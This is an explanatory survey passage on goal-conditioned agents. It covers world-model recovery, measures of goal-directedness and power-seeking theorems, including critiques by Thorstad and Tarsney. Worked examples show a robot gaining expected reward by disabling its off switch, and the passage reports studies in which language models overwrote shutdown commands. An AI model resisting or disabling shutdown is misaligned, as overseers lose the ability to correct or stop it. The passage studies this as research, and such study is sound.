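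For example, suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with an unknown probability and then closes again. The robot presses a red or a blue button and then pushes the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most r times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than r times. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most 6 openings is 35% and the chance of at most 7 is 62%, so the best robot presses blue when r is 6 and red when r is 7. An observer who raises r from 0 sees the robot switch from blue to red at 7 and can estimate the probability as 7/10 without pushing the door. A less competent robot may switch a little too early or too late.

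With longer sequences, the estimate becomes more precise. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption of uniform competence. Its average performance was still good enough to recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer sequences. A follow-up paper, *World Models in Pieces* (2026), replaces that assumption with separate guarantees for individual transitions.

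The theorem supports fewer conclusions about ordinary goal-conditioned agents than its title suggests. The goal "eventually reach this state" has depth 1, and at that depth the theorem gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from a policy that is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action. An agent that can reach any single target state lies between such a policy and the agents the theorem covers, because it may need many steps but has only one target. The guarantee requires competence at sequences, which the previous section classified as history-domain goals. It also doesn't cover a corridor with a pit that the robot can't leave, because the robot can't reach the other states from the pit.

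The theorem also doesn't show what an agent is aiming for. Its procedure recovers the environment from the policy and a known goal. Inferring a goal from behaviour is the reverse problem, and usually requires a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues emphasise that they prove the policy contains information about the environment, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that meets the bound does achieve the goals it receives, but only in the environment where the bound holds. The CoinRun agent failed after its environment changed, and the theorem doesn't rule out a similar change of behaviour.

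### Measuring which goal a policy pursues

Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent had the wrong goal or had lost its skills. In a small grid, they compared a path's likelihood under policies that each pursue some target cell with its likelihood under arbitrary policies. A path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that got stuck had a probability of 0.0674. Such a test can detect that an agent is pursuing something, even if it isn't the specified target.

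In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, a measure of how well a particular goal predicts a policy's behaviour. For a given utility function, they find the most random policy with each achievable average score. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the observed behaviour and compare its predictions with uniform guessing.

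Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor and makes one decision, left or right. The command is equally likely to name either end. These are the scores in bits for three robots and two possible goals:

| What the robot does | Goal: reach the commanded end | Goal: go left |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 |
| Always goes to the other end | 1 | 0 |

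The measure separates the robot that follows its target from the one that ignores it. But if every command in the test said "left", a robot that always went left would score 1 on both goals, just as the original CoinRun levels couldn't distinguish going to the coin from going to the end of the level. The last robot shows that a high score doesn't mean the robot obeys its commands. The definition includes every achievable average score, even those worse than chance, so consistently avoiding the target counts as much as consistently reaching it, and an evaluator also has to check the success rate.

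*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that this definition has conceptual and technical problems and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One difficulty is that an observer has to decide which goals to look for. Goal-conditioned agents make this easier, because their goal space provides one candidate goal for each target. But it doesn't include substitutes such as "go left", so an evaluator still has to think of those. In CoinRun, researchers needed a test with a permeable wall to discover that the agent was going right rather than to the wall.

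## Does aiming at a target state give an agent reasons to gain power?

Suppose an agent does pursue the target it receives. Some researchers argue that a capable agent would then have reasons to stay active, keep its options open and gather resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. They call this idea *instrumental convergence*. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats a well-known illustration, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't value its own survival, because otherwise the coffee won't arrive.

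The claim is easier to check for goal-conditioned agents because their possible goals can be listed and counted. For example, a robot at a dock can either switch itself off permanently or drive into a hall. From the hall it can go on to a kitchen, an office or a store room. It can stay in the hall or in any of the rooms, but once it leaves the dock it can't return or switch itself off.

If the target state is the dock, neither pressing the switch nor entering the hall helps. The other five possible targets are off, hall, kitchen, office and store room. Pressing the switch is the right first move only for the off state. The other four all require the robot to enter the hall, though the hall is the target in only one case. An observer who knows only that someone picked one of the five at random should expect the robot to enter the hall, at odds of four to one.

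### Theorems about optimal agents

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into theorems. They consider environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state. By power they mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging, over the rewards the agent might have, how well it could do from a given state:

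POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for the reward R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 1/2 when it is off, the average of one such number. In the hall its power is 4/5, the average of the highest of four such numbers. If the reward is instead 1 in one target state, chosen at random from the five, and 0 in the others, its power is 1/5 when it is off and 4/5 in the hall. With target states as goals, power is therefore the share of targets the robot can still reach and hold.

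These numbers depend on which rewards are likely. If the only possible reward is 1 for being off, the off state has as much power as any state can have. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by taking any reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. If a function makes switching off strictly better than entering the hall, exchanging the rewards for "off" and "hall" gives a function that makes the hall better, and this exchange never turns two different functions into the same one. So among the shuffled versions of any reward function, at least as many favour entering the hall as favour switching off.

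The argument works because the robot can stay in the hall from the first step on, just as it can stay in the off state. If it couldn't stop in the hall, every room would be a step further away than the off state, and discounting could change the answer. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.95 per step for being off is worth 8.55, while a reward of 1 per step in the kitchen, starting one step later, is worth only 8.1. Turner and colleagues therefore prove separate results for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, for which a delay doesn't matter. Such agents tend not to settle in any one state, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which they can't leave. In Pac-Man, moving into a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings.

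Turner and colleagues state several limits to these results. An agent that avoids settling in a state may still pass through it. They also construct an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most rewards. Their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can see in full. The suggestion that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

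### Counting without assuming optimality

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider any decision procedure with an adjustable input θ, such as a reward function. Let p(B | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set B. The *orbit* of θ contains every version of θ that shuffling can produce. For example, suppose a Pac-Man game has three endings, worth 10 for meeting the ghost, 5 for a cherry and 0 for an apple. The orbit has six members, one for each way of assigning the three numbers to the endings. Meeting the ghost is best in two of them, and a fruit is best in four.

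Outcomes in B beat outcomes in A for "most" inputs, by a factor of n, if every orbit satisfies

(number of θ′ with p(B | θ′) > p(A | θ′)) ≥ n · (number of θ′ with p(B | θ′) < p(A | θ′))

A procedure is *parametrically retargetable* from A to B, n times over, if there are n permutations with these properties:

1. Each one turns any input that favours A into an input that favours B.
2. The resulting inputs are ones that the procedure could actually receive.
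3. Different permutations never produce the same input.

The "most" inequality follows by counting. Suppose k inputs in an orbit favour A. A permutation never sends two inputs to the same input, so each of the n permutations turns those k inputs into k distinct inputs that favour B. By the third property, these n groups of k inputs don't overlap, so the orbit contains at least n · k inputs that favour B.

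When the reward is 1 in a target state and 0 elsewhere, shuffling it can only move the 1 to another state. The orbit therefore contains exactly the rewards for every possible target, and "most permutations" means "most target states". For the robot at the dock, A contains only the off state and B contains the other four outcomes. Four permutations each swap "off" with one of the others, so n = 4. Ranking all five outcomes gives the same ratio, since "off" comes first in 24 of the 120 possible orders and another outcome comes first in 96.

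The count changes if several states can satisfy a goal, as with feature goals. Suppose each goal consists of two of the five outcomes, and reaching either counts as success regardless of timing. Of the ten possible pairs, six require the hall, none requires the switch, and four can be satisfied either way. If arriving sooner is better, the switch is the better choice for three of those four, because switching off is quicker than driving through the hall to a room. So shutdown can satisfy a broad goal, and an agent that values arriving sooner may even prefer it.

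An agent can be parametrically retargetable even if a user can't redirect it. For example, an agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the five outcomes at random has this property, while an agent that always switches itself off doesn't. The random agent qualifies because it picks from B 80% of the time whatever its input.

### The target as the adjustable input

In Turner and Tadepalli's examples, θ is usually the reward function that designers use to train an agent, so each permutation of θ means training another agent. With a goal-conditioned agent, θ can be the target state instead. Permuting θ then only means giving the same network a different target, so the theorem applies to something users actually do.

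The second property now requires the new target to lie in the goal space G, which often excludes the interesting cases. For the simulated arm that pushes a box, G contains only positions on the table, so it excludes targets such as "arm switched off" or "box on the floor". If the arm knocks the box off the table, it can't reach any of its targets, so every goal in G gives it a reason to keep the box on the table. That is power in the formal sense, but it is harmless and doesn't involve the arm resisting anyone.

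The first property, retargetability, requires some competence. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that is hard because rewards are rare. If the only reward is for being in the starting state, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If that reward were moved to the game's final state, a retargetable algorithm would learn to finish the game, but most algorithms never reach that state. A standard deep Q-network doesn't leave the first room however the rewards are rearranged. An algorithm that explores better, such as Go-Explore, probably could be redirected this way. Turner and Tadepalli expect retargetability, and with it the tendency to gain power, to grow as algorithms improve. They describe the application to future real-world agents as speculation.

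Whether an agent tends to stay alive also depends on whether it chooses among actions or final states. Suppose the character in Montezuma's Revenge dies unless it first climbs down a ladder. If a procedure picks the first action by comparing rewards assigned to each of the five actions, it will usually pick a different action and die. A procedure that picks a final state will usually climb down, because most final states require the character to survive. Goal-conditioned agents act like the procedure that picks a final state, at least when they succeed.

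Counting targets also doesn't show how often users will request each one. If users tell the robot at the dock to switch off half the time and ask for each of the other four states one time in eight, it should press the switch as often as it enters the hall, although four of the five targets favour the hall. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their "most" gives every shuffled version equal weight and that designers try to choose good rewards. Designers of goal-conditioned agents know the distribution of training goals because they chose it, and they could record which targets users request.

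### Arriving, staying and making sure

A target gives an agent different reasons to protect itself depending on whether the agent has to reach the target or stay there. Suppose a robot is 5 steps from its target, with γ = 0.99. At the start of each step, there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good, after which it earns no reward. The robot could first spend 10 steps disabling the switch and returning to where it started. The table gives the expected return for each plan.

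| Plan | Reward of 1 on arrival, then the task ends | Reward of 1 for every step at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target | 0.914 | 45.9 |
| Disable the switch, then go | 0.786 | 78.6 |

Disabling the switch wastes time if the task ends on arrival, but it is much better than leaving the switch alone if the robot has to stay, because the robot would otherwise expect to lose most of its future reward. The physical situation and the target are the same in both columns.

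If the task ends when the robot reaches the target, the robot has no reason to protect itself afterwards, but it can have one before then. In this example, disabling the switch is the better choice whenever the target is more than 20 steps away, because someone is more likely to interrupt a longer trip. If the robot instead receives a penalty for every step, it may prefer to be shut down because that ends the penalties early, as falling into the pit did in the corridor.

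An agent can sometimes be shut down without losing its target state. If a robot arm has placed a box on its target spot, the box will normally stay there after someone cuts the power. The arm then has no incentive to prevent the shutdown, provided the success test keeps counting the box's position. A humanoid robot that has to stand at its target would fall over without power. The incentive to avoid shutdown is therefore strongest when the target state needs constant maintenance or when someone else might undo it.

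Real agents already show a modest version of the difference between reaching a target and staying there. The humanoid that Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues trained fell over on arrival until its objective required it to stay at the target. Falling over is different from being shut down, but an agent that needs to act later has the same reason to avoid both. The humanoid learned to preserve its ability to act only when its objective required that ability later.

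Uncertainty also gives an agent reason to be cautious. If it is 98% sure of success, it may be able to raise this to 99.9% by checking its work or adding a safeguard. With γ = 0.99, a check that takes one step is worthwhile if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1/0.99, or about 1.010. Going from 98% to 99.9% multiplies the chance by 1.019, so the check is worthwhile, but going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by only 1.009, so it isn't. If the agent is instead scored only at the end of a fixed episode, with no discount, using spare steps doesn't lower its score, so any improvement is worth making, however small. Goals with a yes-or-no test can therefore encourage endless precautions unless a discount or a penalty for effort limits them.

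### Goals over histories

Turner has also examined goals over histories, and found that the result depends on what the history records. Suppose a program controls a robot by radio. Its first command either switches the robot off or leaves it on. It then sends three more commands, each naming the kitchen, the office or the store room. If the robot is on, it goes to the named room and reports its location, but if it is off, it does nothing and the program receives no reply.

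| What the goal depends on | Possibilities with the robot off | Possibilities with the robot on |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's final state | 1 | 3 |
| The sequence of reports | 1 | 27 |
| The sequence of commands and reports | 27 | 27 |

If the goal assigns a separate value to each sequence of reports, which Turner calls an observation history, only 1 of the 28 sequences requires switching the robot off. With ten commands instead of three, there are 59,049 sequences with the robot on and still only one with it off. The tendency to keep the robot running is far stronger than with goals over final states, where the ratio stays at three to one.

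The tendency disappears if the goal also depends on the commands. The program can still send 27 sequences of commands to a robot that is off, and such a goal can value each sequence differently, even though the robot stays silent every time. Every history with the robot off can be matched with one in which it is on. So for each goal that favours leaving the robot on, shuffling gives one that favours switching it off. Shah's twitching robot has a goal that depends on the commands.

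Turner concludes that the tendency to keep options open comes from caring about what happens rather than which actions the agent takes. Target states belong in the first row of the table, where the tendency is moderate. A state-domain goal therefore restricts behaviour enough to avoid Shah's triviality, and the same restriction gives an agent a reason to stay active. But Turner has since called these results practically irrelevant to alignment, because rewards aren't goals and real policies aren't optimal.

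### From keeping options open to taking control

A robot that prefers a hall to an off switch is far from one that would disempower humanity, and the philosopher David Thorstad focuses on that gap. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

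In Thorstad's view, the theorems mostly support the claim that an agent with harmful goals would resist being shut down, and don't establish that its goals would be harmful in the first place. An agent can gain power in Turner's sense in order to save whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

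The bank example applies poorly to a pure target-state agent. A robot whose reward depends only on the position of a box has no respect for the law to weigh against that goal, unless its designers add penalties. But such an agent usually can't do anything drastic either. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises a related objection that he calls the wise fool problem. He argues that arguments about catastrophe assume an agent clever enough to overpower humanity, yet model it as a simple reward learner that can't represent reasons against doing so. Whether anyone will build a very capable agent with a goal as narrow as a target coordinate is an empirical question that theorems about permutations can't answer.

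Thorstad's 2026 paper also questions the counting itself. It replaces the single off state with a set of connected states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the robot at the dock has ten of these states, ten of its fourteen targets give it a reason to enter Dreamland. By the theorems' logic, designers could make agents harmless by giving them a large enough Dreamland. Defenders could reply that a sensible agent would treat all these states as nearly the same. But then the number of states on each side would no longer predict what agents will do, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

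This is a serious problem for arguments about arbitrary goals, but less so for goal-conditioned agents, because their designers decide which differences between states matter by choosing the goal space. If a goal specifies only a location, ten states with the same location but different numbers of sheep are a single target. The number of targets is then meaningful, but it reflects the designers' choices rather than a general fact about goals.

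Thorstad's third objection is that permutations don't tell us how an agent will behave, because an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and the fact that someone could swap these numbers doesn't mean he might easily have wanted to rob her. The 2024 paper adds that the theorems don't account for the judgement of designers, who don't pick rewards by shuffling. This objection is strong when the permutations describe agents that nobody would train, and weaker when a user can swap one target for another by typing a different number. Even then, the theorem describes the range of possible requests, and predicting what an agent will do also requires knowing which ones people make.

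Tarsney defends part of the original claim. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, with utilities drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose a branch of a decision tree that gives it strictly more probability distributions over outcomes to choose from. However, most real choices give an agent some options and remove others. He also proves that no notion of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict what such agents will choose.

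His proof considers five possible outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other four equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/7, with 1/7 for each of the rest. Suppose the agent wants exactly one outcome, which is a goal with the same form as a target state. It gets that outcome with probability 1/4 under the first option and 3/7 under the second, so it takes the second. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome succeeds for certain under the first option and with probability 6/7 under the second, so it takes the first. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the kind of goal.

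Knowing that an agent has a single target state removes some of this ambiguity, because an observer can count how many targets favour each of any two options. Tarsney also notes that the ambiguity matters less when an agent has a realistic chance of nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted. He doesn't argue that real agents will have random goals. He also points out that power need not come at other people's expense. For example, if everyone in a group would happily accept anyone's choice of pizza, each of them has complete power over the order.

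### Has anyone tested this on goal-conditioned agents?

No published experiment appears to have tested the prediction on trained goal-conditioned agents. Such a test could give an agent many different targets and count how often it protects its ability to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that power-seeking has been proven for optimal policies under certain assumptions and measured in small grid worlds with a toolkit called POWERplay. According to the paper, whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost is still an open question.

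The closest experiments are on language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which models solving a series of maths problems were told midway to shut down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a later study in which models with access to tools interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. An agent with an unfinished goal would be expected to behave this way, but these results are weak evidence about target states because language models were trained on a lot of text about machines that resist being switched off, their goals come as text, and the tests didn't compare behaviour across a set of interchangeable targets.

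A direct test would be easy to run in simulation. Researchers could put an off switch in one of the standard mazes, train an agent on many targets, and vary the distance to the target, the chance that someone uses the switch, and whether the agent has to stay at the target. The calculation above predicts that an agent will disable the switch more often when it must stay at a distant target than when it only has to reach a nearby one. Moving the switch to an unfamiliar place at test time would help show whether the agent was responding to the risk or repeating a route that training rewarded.
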